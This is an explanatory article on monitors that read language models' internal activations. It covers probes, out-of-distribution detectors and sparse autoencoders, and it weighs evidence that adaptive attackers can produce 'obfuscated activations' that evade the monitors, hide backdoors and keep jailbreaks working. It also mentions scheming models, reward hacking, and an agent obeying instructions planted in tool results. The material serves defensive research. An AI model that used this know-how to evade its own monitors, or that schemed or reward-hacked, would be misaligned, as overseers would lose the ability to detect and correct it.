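# Obfuscated activations and the reliability of defenses that read a language model's internal states

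## How monitors read a language model's activations

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that write text one piece at a time. Their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, but people keep finding ways around the refusals. Developers therefore add monitors, separate detectors that flag conversations that look dangerous. Many monitors are themselves language models that read the text. A latent-space monitor needs less computation and instead reads the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes on its way to an output. Harmful behavior may leave traces in the activations even when the wording reveals little. The main concern is obfuscated activations, which a monitor scores as harmless although the behavior it should detect is present. Both the monitor's ability to detect harmful behavior and its vulnerability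 to obfuscation depend on what it computes and which activations it reads.

### Activations, tokens and layers

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, usually several thousand numbers long, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. Each layer adds something to each token's vector, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens, so that the vector for "bank" reflects whether the sentence is about rivers or money. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and most monitors take their activations from it. A prompt of n tokens produces n vectors at each layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which describes monitors at Google DeepMind, writes the vectors at one layer as a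 matrix with one column per token.

The same model given the same text produces the same activations, so the activations contain no information about the input that isn't already in the text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows formally that an ideal detector that saw everything the model saw could do at least as well without the activations. Real detectors are far from ideal, and activations can help them because the model has already done much of the work of interpreting the text by the middle layers, and a very small classifier can use the result.

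### Jailbreaks and backdoors

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give harmful help it was trained to refuse. The most worrying jailbreaks are universal, meaning that one strategy works on most of the target questions in a domain, such as chemical or biological weapons. This definition comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's defenses.

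A backdoor is behavior that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes ordinary tests. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, stress that the supervisor does not know the trigger.

The difference matters when choosing a monitor. Harmful requests are easy to collect or generate, so a developer can train a jailbreak detector on them, but someone who suspects a backdoor usually has no example of it.

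### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that developers train on activations to detect one concept, such as harmfulness. The linear probe is the simplest. It multiplies each number in an activation vector x by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

score = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Developers run the model on labeled texts, save the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible, leaving the model itself unchanged.

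Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that training a linear probe produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The activation (2, 1) then gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 before the sigmoid, and (3, 3) gives 6 − 3 − 1 = 2, so both score about 0.88. They differ by (1, 2), a direction along which the weights cancel out, so an activation could move any distance along it without changing the score. A linear probe cannot tell apart activations that differ only in such directions. There is one in this example, and there are 4,095 independent ones in Llama-3.1-8B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 numbers.

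A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe puts one or more layers of simple nonlinear units between the activation and the score. This lets it separate activations with a bent boundary, while a linear probe can only use a straight one. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, used both an MLP with 512 hidden units and logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe. Using an MLP changes which activations share a score, but many still do, because any continuous function that reduces thousands of numbers to one must assign the same value to many different inputs.

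### Out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector needs no examples of the behavior it should catch, which makes it the natural choice against an unknown backdoor. Developers fit it to normal activations, and it flags those unlike them. A common version records the mean μ of the activations on trusted data and their covariance Σ, which describes how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The score of a new activation is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

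distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The formula measures distance in units of normal variation. If the mean is (0, 0), the variances are 4 and 0.25, and there is no correlation, the point (2, 0) lies at distance √(4/4) = 1 and the point (0, 2) at √(4/0.25) = 4, although both are at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean. The second point is the suspicious one because normal activations hardly vary in that direction. *DUP* (2025), a defense against backdoors, fits a separate distribution of this kind at each of several selected layers and combines the distances.

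How well this works seems to depend heavily on the model and the task. Johnston and his co-authors fine-tuned two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. They fitted detectors to easy questions with the first set of names, then tested whether hard questions with the second set stood out. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous example scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). One detector, which refines the Mahalanobis distance with unlabeled test data, averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's tasks outside arithmetic, many detectors did little better than chance. The tasks were simple and the faults were not malicious, so the results are weak evidence of how detectable a real backdoor would be. They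 still point to a weakness in the principle, since the detector measures how unusual an activation is, and a rare but innocent request can be more unusual than a harmful one.

### Sparse autoencoders

The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything to a person, because a model spreads one concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, some of them interpretable. Its encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original from that list. *How GPT learns layer by layer*, to take one standard formulation, *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), gives the training objective as

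‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation and h the list of features. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes feature activity. Other SAEs simply keep the k largest features and set the rest to zero. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained one at OpenAI with about half a million features, of which 64 were active on each token.

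In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) built detectors on top of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in two steps. They first computed each feature's average activity on positive and on negative examples and kept the features with the largest gap, typically 16 or 128 of them. They then trained a logistic regression on those features alone. SAEs can also be used for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Johnston's group tried counting the features that were active on a new input but had never been active on trusted data.

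When a detector reads the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a person can look up what it relies on. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues did this in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, preliminary work from Anthropic, and discovered that their classifier had picked up an accidental regularity in its synthetic training data. Whether SAEs also improve detection is unsettled. Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent gain over ordinary probes across 113 datasets, whereas Tillman and Mossing found that SAE features beat raw activations when they took each feature's maximum over the whole passage. Kantamneni and colleagues mostly read only the last token, which may explain part of the disagreement, but when they used several tokens, simple methods without an SAE again kept up. Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the reconstruction error alone, the part of the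 activation that the features don't capture. It performed about as well as one trained on the features, so a detector that reads only the features misses usable information. The researchers suspected that traces of the features survive in the error.

### From many vectors to one score

A model produces thousands of activation vectors during a conversation, and a monitor must reduce them to one number to decide whether to raise an alarm. Some monitors read a single token position. *When Benchmarks Lie* uses the last token of the user's message, when the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer. Other monitors score every token and combine the scores, and the method of combining them has large effects.

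In a 1,000-token prompt, a probe might assign a score of 5 (before the sigmoid) to ten adjacent harmful tokens and −1 to all the others. The mean score is −0.94, which looks harmless. The maximum is 5, which looks harmful, but a harmless prompt with one stray token at 5 and the rest at −1 would have the same maximum. Averaging the scores over every window of ten adjacent tokens and taking the highest average separates the two cases, giving 5 for the harmful prompt and −0.4 for the harmless one.

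An attention probe learns the weighting instead. It scores tokens with one vector, v, and weights them with another, q, in proportion to e^(q·x). If q·x is 6 on the ten harmful tokens and 0 elsewhere, those ten get 80% of the weight and the prompt scores 3.8. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens with the same ten harmful ones, their share falls to 4% and the score falls to −0.8.

Kramár and colleagues saw this dilution in practice. They trained probes for cyberattack requests on short prompts and tested them on very long ones filled out with software code. The linear probe that averaged across the prompt missed 99% of the attacks, and an attention probe missed 88%. An attention probe that took the maximum over short windows missed 3% and wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts. A version that relied on single highest-scoring tokens missed 0.4% but wrongly flagged 7.8% of the ordinary prompts.

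Attention weighting and the plain mean sometimes work better than the maximum. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a mistake could do serious damage. Those two methods were among the best, while using the last token did consistently poorly. Their explanation is that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. The maximum did nearly as well on one set of medical records, where a few specific words may have been enough to determine the stakes.

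A monitor's designers must also decide which layers to read and how to combine them. McKenzie's team read only layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, chosen by cross-validation. *GAVEL* (2026), which builds safety rules out of activation detectors, describes averaging each token's vectors across layers as a common step. Anthropic's probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* joins the vectors from all layers end to end and learns a weight for every number. In tests on past jailbreak attempts, about 1.4% got through, and every version with fewer layers did worse.

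### Reading the prompt or reading the answer

A prompt monitor classifies a request before the model has written anything. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues chose to monitor prompts in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* because the monitor and the model process the same text and can share computation, and because prompts account for the vast majority of tokens. But a prompt doesn't show whether the model would have refused anyway, and the purpose of some requests becomes clear only once the answer begins.

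An answer monitor reads the activations as the model writes and can stop the model partway. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) applied this kind of monitor to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The activations often revealed the behavior while the text still looked benign. The paper recommends such monitors as an early warning, alongside judges that check the finished answer.

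Training a probe to score unfinished answers is harder because the label "harmful" applies to the whole exchange. The first sentences of a harmful exchange may be innocent, but ordinary training would push the probe to score them higher. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens and, in training, give the most weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm, so the probe can still give an innocent opening a low score.

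Judging the answer together with the prompt also helps. When the same researchers replaced separate prompt and answer classifiers with one that read both together, the rate of serious vulnerabilities found in adversarial testing fell by about half, from 13 in 695,000 queries to 2 in 226,000. Those counts are small, and the classifiers read text rather than activations. A probe on the answer's activations already gets some of this context, because each token's vector draws on the prompt.

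### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

A monitor flags a conversation only when its score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful conversations but also flags more benign ones. Researchers often report recall at a fixed false positive rate. Recall at a 1% false positive rate is the share of harmful conversations that a monitor catches when its threshold flags at most 1% of benign ones.

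When harm is rare, even a 1% false positive rate makes most alarms false. Among 1,000,000 conversations of which 100 are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall at that rate catches 90 and wrongly flags 9,999, so about one alarm in 112 is real. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and the same recall, about one in twelve would be real. McKenzie's best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate, against 55% for the best LLM monitor tested, and the team concluded that neither could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. The demands on a monitor are lower in a cascade, where it screens all traffic using little compute and passes doubtful cases to a classifier that uses more.

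AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. A clear example is Gao's test of a probe meant to predict whether an AI agent would carry out planted instructions it had just read in a tool result. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once in ten attempts. Gao had required 40 such cases in advance and so treats the test as too small to settle much.

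False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate, ten independent checks of a harmless task have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one false alarm. By Gao's calculation, an operator setting the threshold needs at least 59 independent benign cases to be 95% confident of staying within a 5% false alarm rate. The same formula gives 299 cases for a 1% rate. The guarantee covers only new cases that resemble those used to set the threshold. In the agent experiment, thresholds meant for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates between 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

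## The case for monitoring activations

Supporters of activation monitoring argue that because a model's activations produce its output, a monitor that reads them might catch harmful behavior at its source, whatever words the user or the model chooses. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano et al., 2024) describes the most hopeful version of this idea. If a model could give harmful help only when its activations pointed in one particular direction, a linear probe that measured this direction would catch every harmful answer, because an attacker who removed the signal would also remove the behavior. A text filter has no such link to the behavior. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends activation monitors partly for this reason, as one layer of defense alongside text filters.

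Supporters also expect a model to detect more harmful requests than it refuses. Safety training can act mainly on the first few words of a reply, and persuasive framing can keep a model from refusing, but the activations might still mark the request as harmful. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) identifies this as one of two claims behind activation monitors. The other is that a large model may extract more information from a prompt than an ordinary text classifier does.

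### The cost of a probe

The most secure part of the case is cost. The protected model computes its activations anyway, so a linear probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. In Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues work out the cost of a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They assume 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each, which gives

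2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier has to run a whole model, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Even the small Gemma 3 4B needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. If the true dimensions were twice those assumed, the classifier would still need about 10,000 times as many operations as the probe.

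Probes take so little computation that a developer can score every token of every conversation and run a larger classifier only on doubtful cases. On recorded jailbreaks, a cascade of this kind let fewer attacks through than a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 did alone, and it used about one-hundredth of the computation. Kramár and colleagues found a similar advantage at Google DeepMind. Their probe had a weighted error of 2.6% on cyberattack prompts, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor and 3.7% for the smaller Flash Lite, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of either model. The weighting counts one false alarm on ordinary traffic as much as ten missed attacks. Passing the least certain 8% of prompts to Flash brought the error below that of the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide.

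### How Anthropic trained its probe

The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ uses Claude Sonnet 4's activations to score unfinished answers, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. If a harmful and a harmless exchange start with the same text, ordinary training moves the scores for that text towards 0.5, halfway between harmless and harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores over 16 tokens so that a single stray token cannot raise an alarm, and they solve the labeling problem by weighting the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. If z_t is the smoothed score at position t, that position gets the softmax weight

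w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ_s e^(z_s/τ)

where the sum runs over all positions s and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. Consider a harmful exchange with 90 positions in a harmless opening, each scoring −4, and 10 harmful positions, each scoring 3. With equal weights the average loss is 3.6, nearly all of it from the opening, and training would push the opening's scores up. With softmax weights the opening has 0.8% of the weight and the loss is only 0.08, so the probe can go on scoring the opening as harmless.

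In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the penalty on positions where the probe assigns a high probability of harm. This suits a monitor that stops an answer at the first flag, since a single false flag would cut off a harmless reply. Smoothing and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and the combination reduced them most.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed training data. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier and better than a classifier about a third of that size.

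The probe performed worse when it read fewer layers, so useful signals are evidently spread through the model. A linear probe needs little enough compute to read every layer. But it flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did. The test may also understate the danger, because it counted an attack as stopped even if the flag came after the model had written part of a harmful answer.

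### Ordinary jailbreaks

If a probe has learned to detect harmfulness and not just the style of its training examples, it should recognize jailbreaks it has never seen. Bailey and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They trained probes on benign conversations and on plainly worded harmful requests with harmful answers, then ran the probes on successful jailbreaks from several well-known methods. At a 1% false positive rate, the logistic regression and MLP probes had a median detection rate of over 90% across jailbreak types.

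Supporters explain this by arguing that a disguise changes how a request looks, but the model must still work out what the user wants in order to help. Probes that read the answer's activations did best, which fits this explanation because the model is producing the harmful content by then. The reported figure is a median, so the probes may have done worse on some types of disguise.

Kramár and colleagues found larger differences on jailbreaks that their probes had not seen in training. On cyberattack requests altered with published jailbreaks, their chosen probe missed 2.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%, and a linear probe that averaged over the prompt missed 70%. On another set of requests, reworded by a language model, the chosen probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Good detection of one family of jailbreaks therefore doesn't reliably predict good detection of another, especially for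 the probe.

### Signals that text classifiers miss

Anthropic's experiments offer some evidence that probes detect different things from text classifiers. The probe's scores matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than two text classifiers' scores matched each other. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier also cut successful attacks far more than combining the two text classifiers did. Part of this advantage may come simply from using a different model to process the same text, since the probe reads Sonnet 4's activations and the classifiers are separate models.

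Probes have outperformed simple text classifiers, but by uneven margins. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports an AUROC between 0.878 and 0.931 for probes on four models, tested on *XSTest*, a set of prompts in which alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless requests. The best classifier based on words or prompt length scored 0.728. The probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20 on prompts from another benchmark, *OR-Bench*.

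Mishra and colleagues compared linear probes with a stronger baseline, a classifier trained on the same examples but using sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate small model produces to summarize a text. They tested both on 2,248 requests reworded to make harmful ones look harmless or harmless ones look harmful. Across 15 models, a linear probe on the last token of the request typically scored only 0.015 AUROC higher than the classifier. At the same false alarm rate, the probe caught about as many harmful requests as the model itself refused.

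The exception was harmful requests wrapped in a legitimate-sounding argument, where the probe beat the embedding classifier by 0.11 AUROC, with a clear advantage in all 15 models, though it needed 2,000 training examples of each class. This is close to the situation supporters have in mind. Reading the activations just before the reply caught more harmful prompts overall, 44% compared with 32% for refusals, but those activations largely followed the model's own decision whether to refuse, so a monitor that depends on them is of little use when a jailbreak has changed that decision.

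A developer could also run the model again over a finished transcript and read the new activations, so it matters whether the original activations contain information the new ones lack. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a user's hint had changed a model's answer to a moral question. Some monitors read activations from the original run, while others read activations from the same model processing a paraphrased or reformatted copy. The original activations gave the best average result in every setting, but by at most 0.014 AUROC over the best alternative. The benefit was often larger when paraphrasing the question changed whether the hint mattered. Most of the useful signal is therefore still available in a second run, and the main advantage of the original activations is that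 they don't require one.

### Very long prompts

Probes need little compute, but that advantage would hardly matter if users could defeat them by pasting in a large file. The first probes that Kramár and colleagues tried did fail on such prompts, which ran to as many as a million tokens, most of them ordinary code. The researchers had trained the probes on short prompts, where a harmful request makes up much of the text, so training did not show how easily ordinary tokens dilute the signal.

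The activations still contained the signal. An attention probe trained on both short and long prompts missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, compared with 88% for the version trained only on short prompts. But the activations did not fit in the memory of the researchers' chips, and training cost 22 times as much.

They therefore looked for a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. MultiMax replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

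score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Here y_j is the activation at token j after a small neural network transforms it, and each v_h is a learned set of weights, called a head. Each head scores every token, and the probe adds up the highest score from each head. With two heads whose highest scores are 3 and 2, the total is 5, and adding a million lower-scoring tokens doesn't change it.

But when a probe takes the maximum over tokens, each extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would raise a false alarm about 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time. In tests, three versions of MultiMax missed at most 0.4% of long attacks but wrongly flagged 8%, 44% and 82% of ordinary long prompts. For further experiments, the team chose an attention probe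 that takes the highest weighted average over ten adjacent tokens. This probe beat the earlier designs by a statistically significant margin. A variant had a lower test error but far larger error bars.

### Larger models are easier to probe

A developer must train a new probe for every new model, so it would help to know in advance how well one will work. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models from five families, using up to a million labeled examples for each of six tasks. They built the examples in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. One true statement is "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", and its false counterpart replaces "Army" with "Marine Corps". A probe can't solve this task by learning which words tend to appear in false statements.

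They measured error as E = 1 − AUROC. For judging truth in the Qwen2.5 family, with a million labels and a probe of Anthropic's all-layer design, the error followed

E(N) = 0.15 N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 7^(−0.22) is about 0.65, so the predicted error is about 0.098 and the AUROC about 0.90. For the 72-billion-parameter model the formula gives 0.059, and the measured error was 0.056. Each doubling in size cuts the error by about 14%, so halving it takes a model about 23 times as large.

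Larger models also need fewer labels. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, while the largest needed about 240. The same form of law fit the other model families and tasks, with different constants. Doubling the model's size cut the error by 24% in Qwen3.5 but by only 7% in Ministral-3. Laws fitted to the smaller models in a family predicted the error for the next size up to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

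Supporters find this trend encouraging because the models that most need monitoring may also be the easiest to monitor. But an AUROC of 0.90 is far too low for a monitor when harmful requests are rare, and the largest model in the study had only 72 billion parameters.

### What fixed tests leave out

All of these accuracy tests used existing prompts and exchanges, so nobody could see an attempt fail and change the next one in response. Anthropic's 1.4% is an average over past attempts, but an attacker who learns which attempts get through can repeat and refine them. The danger then depends on how hard such attempts are to find, which the average does not measure. The scaling laws have the same limit, since Wu and Wei measured every error on a fixed test set of 36,000 examples. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers,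 who take the defense into account.

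## The case against relying on activation monitors

An adaptive attacker tries to make the model behave harmfully using obfuscated activations, meaning harmful activations that the monitor doesn't flag. Which activations count as obfuscated depends on the monitor, so a second monitor that flags a different set has different blind spots.

Every monitor gives the same score to many different activations, as the example of the two-number probe showed. Whether a model can still behave harmfully when the score is low depends on whether harmful behavior in that model requires one recognizable internal state or can arise from many different ones.

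If there is only one such state, the defender's job is manageable. In this hopeful case, which supporters describe, any failures would be errors in the monitor that more varied training data could correct.

If many internal states can produce the same harmful behavior, a monitor's training set covers only those that its examples happen to produce, and an attacker needs to find only one that the monitor misses. The defender is worst off if some harmful states lie among the activations of ordinary requests, because a monitor that flags that region will also flag ordinary users. It is also possible that harmful states are numerous but few enough for a patient defender to cover.

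### Jailbreaks

Bailey and colleagues found that attackers trying to evade harmfulness probes could cut the probes' recall from 100% to 0% while about 90% of jailbreaks still worked. Probes of the same kind had detected most ordinary jailbreaks, so a monitor's recall depends on whether the attacker is trying to evade it.

A defender can conclude less from a low score when the monitor's recall falls. With 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate, passing the monitor multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by 0.10/0.99, or about a tenth. With 0% recall at the same false positive rate, the factor is 1/0.99, so the odds are almost unchanged.

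Attacks that evaded one monitor sometimes evaded others too, including monitors of a different type. Keeping the choice of monitor secret therefore offers limited protection, and so does adding more monitors of similar design. Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they missed the same attacks. Anthropic found that a probe and a text classifier complement each other, but this result came from recorded attacks. The two monitors' errors might overlap more once attackers adapt to both.

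Researchers retrained monitors on earlier failures for more than 70 rounds, and the monitors still missed new attacks. The retrained monitors caught all the earlier attacks, so they had enough capacity to learn from them. An operator who retrains after every incident could also have a monitor that catches every past attack, whether or not new attacks are getting harder to find. The effort that the next successful attack takes is a better measure of progress than the share of past attacks caught.

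### Backdoors

An attacker who controlled training could hide a backdoor from most of the detectors tested, which matters to anyone who downloads a model from a publisher they have no reason to trust. An out-of-distribution detector learns what normal activations look like from the model itself, and the attacker has shaped those activations. Fitting a new detector to the finished model did not solve the problem. Activation monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for knowing who trained a model and how.

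An attacker who could only poison the training data partly succeeded, and the backdoors that were harder to detect also worked less reliably. Developers who keep control of the training process can therefore force an attacker to trade reliability for stealth, but a backdoor that works only some of the time can still do serious damage.

Detection also varied a good deal between backdoors, so a test on a single simple example can mislead. Johnston's group had already seen large differences between models whose faults nobody had tried to hide. Developers should test backdoor detectors on varied backdoors, including some designed to be hard to detect, and report the worst result as well as the average. A detector that catches 95% of cases for nine backdoors and none for a tenth has an average recall of 85.5%, but it would miss every attack by someone who knows to use the tenth.

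Researchers also use backdoored models as stand-ins for scheming models, which hide their own aims and behave well until they get a chance to act on them. Nobody knows how closely a scheming model's activations would resemble a backdoored model's. Bailey and colleagues conclude only that developers shouldn't assume scheming will be as easy to detect as a very simple backdoor.

### Sparse autoencoders

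Detectors built on the interpretable features of sparse autoencoders also failed, even though a person can check that those features concern the right subject. In a test where they were supposed to detect code in the database language SQL, their recall was near zero while the model still produced such code.

A label such as "SQL code" describes the text on which a feature is usually active, but a defender needs separate evidence to show that the model can't write SQL without the feature.

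The evidence against one of these detectors is weak because the detector was fragile even on ordinary inputs. It used 30 hand-picked features per layer, and its recall on normal SQL went from 0% to 100% when the researchers loosened the threshold to a 2% false positive rate. The detector that learned weights over all the features also failed, and it is a fairer test.

### Good scores on familiar data

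A monitor can fail on new inputs even when nobody is trying to evade it. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models with between 4 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to separate one collection of harmful requests from one collection of benign ones. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same collections, but only 0% to 43% accurate on two other collections of harmful requests, *HarmBench* and *AdvBench*. Using a larger model did not reliably help, since probes on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did worse than those on the 4-billion version.

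The probes evidently relied on phrasing and alarming vocabulary. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless sentences. Accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100% when the researchers reworded these sentences to remove the typical phrasing. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases also came close to the probes' performance on the familiar data.

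Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful. The models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the requests in the two unseen harmful collections, much better than the probes did. The models had the information needed to recognize these requests, but the probes did not use it.

This experiment puts probes at a disadvantage, because each was trained on only two collections, with at most 500 examples from each, and could succeed by learning how the collections differed in style. Broader training data, or matched pairs like those of Wu and Wei, would remove many of these shortcuts. But the probes failed without an attacker, and a developer who had looked only at the 98% figure would have had no warning.

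### Are the model's representations malleable?

Bailey and colleagues inferred from their results that activations are highly malleable, meaning they can change a great deal while the model's behavior stays the same. One monitor's failure is not enough to support this inference, because a probe that has learned to recognize phrasing will miss harmful requests with unfamiliar phrasing even if the model represents all harmful requests in the same way.

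The retraining experiment is better evidence, because repeated retraining could have replaced a bad shortcut in the monitors with something more general. But it can't show that the supply of obfuscated activations is endless. If each round of retraining closed off one independent direction, 70 rounds would cover 1.7% of the directions in a layer whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. The result is therefore as consistent with a very large but finite number of harmful states as with an endless supply. The researchers accept that more rounds might have produced a robust monitor, though they saw no clear sign of improvement in the rounds they ran.

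Other work has found a more stable signal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They averaged the activations of harmful requests and of harmless requests at each layer, reading them at the last token of the user's instruction. They then scored a new request by which average its activations resembled more:

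score = (1/L) Σ_l [cos(h_l, μ_l,harmful) − cos(h_l, μ_l,harmless)]

Here L is the number of layers, h_l is the activation at layer l, and each μ is an average. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A positive score marks the request as harmful.

This score often stayed positive on two types of successful jailbreak, even though the model no longer refused. Used as a detector, it caught 91% to 100% of one type and 54% to 100% of the other. Jailbreaks that used persuasion were a partial exception, with 42% to 75% detected. The score also barely changed when the researchers fine-tuned a model until it accepted harmful requests.

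There is some causal evidence that the signal concerns harmfulness. Adding the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests to a model's activations on a harmless request made the model more likely to answer that the request could cause harm. Adding a similar direction for refusal generally didn't have this effect. If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, a jailbreak can suppress refusal and leave the harmfulness signal in place, as supporters of monitoring hope.

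Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, also found a simple structure. They trained linear probes for 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. The probes' directions spanned a "strikingly low-rank" subspace, meaning that far fewer than 55 dimensions account for most of the variation among them. Shifting activations along the dominant direction nearly eliminated harmful output with little loss of usefulness.

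Both findings are compatible with those of Bailey and colleagues. The fine-tuning and jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues tested targeted the model's refusals, so nothing pushed the harmfulness signal to change. Shifting activations in one direction suppresses harm, but that doesn't prove that every harmful answer must carry the usual signal. The two studies suggest that representations of harm are fairly orderly under ordinary conditions, and that an attack on refusal alone often leaves them intact. The evasion results are more direct evidence of whether they stay that way when someone has a reason to change them.

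Bailey and colleagues could not make a model's activations almost unrelated to the normal ones without ruining its output. When the cosine similarity between the two fell to about 0.3, the same as for activations from two unrelated prompts, the model's text was mostly incoherent. This suggests that a behavior places some constraint on the activations behind it, though the researchers call the result tentative because a better search might have gone further.

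The limit is less reassuring than it might seem, because evading a probe may require only a small change along the probe's direction. If an activation has length 100 and its component along that direction is 5, removing the component leaves an activation with a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the original. A linear probe could still score the two very differently.

The size of the models is a further reason for caution. The main language-model experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2b (about 8 billion and 2 billion parameters). Wu and Wei's scaling laws can't establish whether the results apply to larger models, since those laws come from fixed tests. A larger model might have a more consistent representation of harm, or it might have more ways to produce the same answer.

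### How the paper's conclusions changed

Bailey and colleagues called activations "highly malleable" in the abstract of their paper's 2025 version and described their results as "a fundamental challenge" to defenses that read them. In the ICLR 2026 abstract, they dropped the phrase about malleability and called the results "nuanced". They reported that some probe designs are more robust than others and suggested changes that would reduce the weakness but not completely fix it.

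Both abstracts report the same central result on jailbreaks, but the researchers infer different things from it. Some of the nuance was already in the 2025 version, whose abstract mentioned that obfuscation made a model worse at writing SQL and whose body reported that probes reading the answer were harder to evade than probes reading the prompt. The newer wording makes the choice of monitor matter more to defenders, who would have little reason to compare activation monitors if all of them were judged unreliable. The newer abstract also drops sparse autoencoders from its examples of vulnerable defenses, but this isn't evidence that they have become safe.

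## What decides whether these defenses hold

In the ICLR abstract, Bailey and colleagues report an "obfuscation tax": a model performs worse on a task when an attacker keeps its activations from revealing that task. If the tax is high, even a monitor that attackers can evade does some good, because the model gives them worse help when they evade it. But a defender can't count on the tax for every task, and how well the defense holds also depends on what the attacker can learn about the monitor and what other defenses surround it.

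### The obfuscation tax

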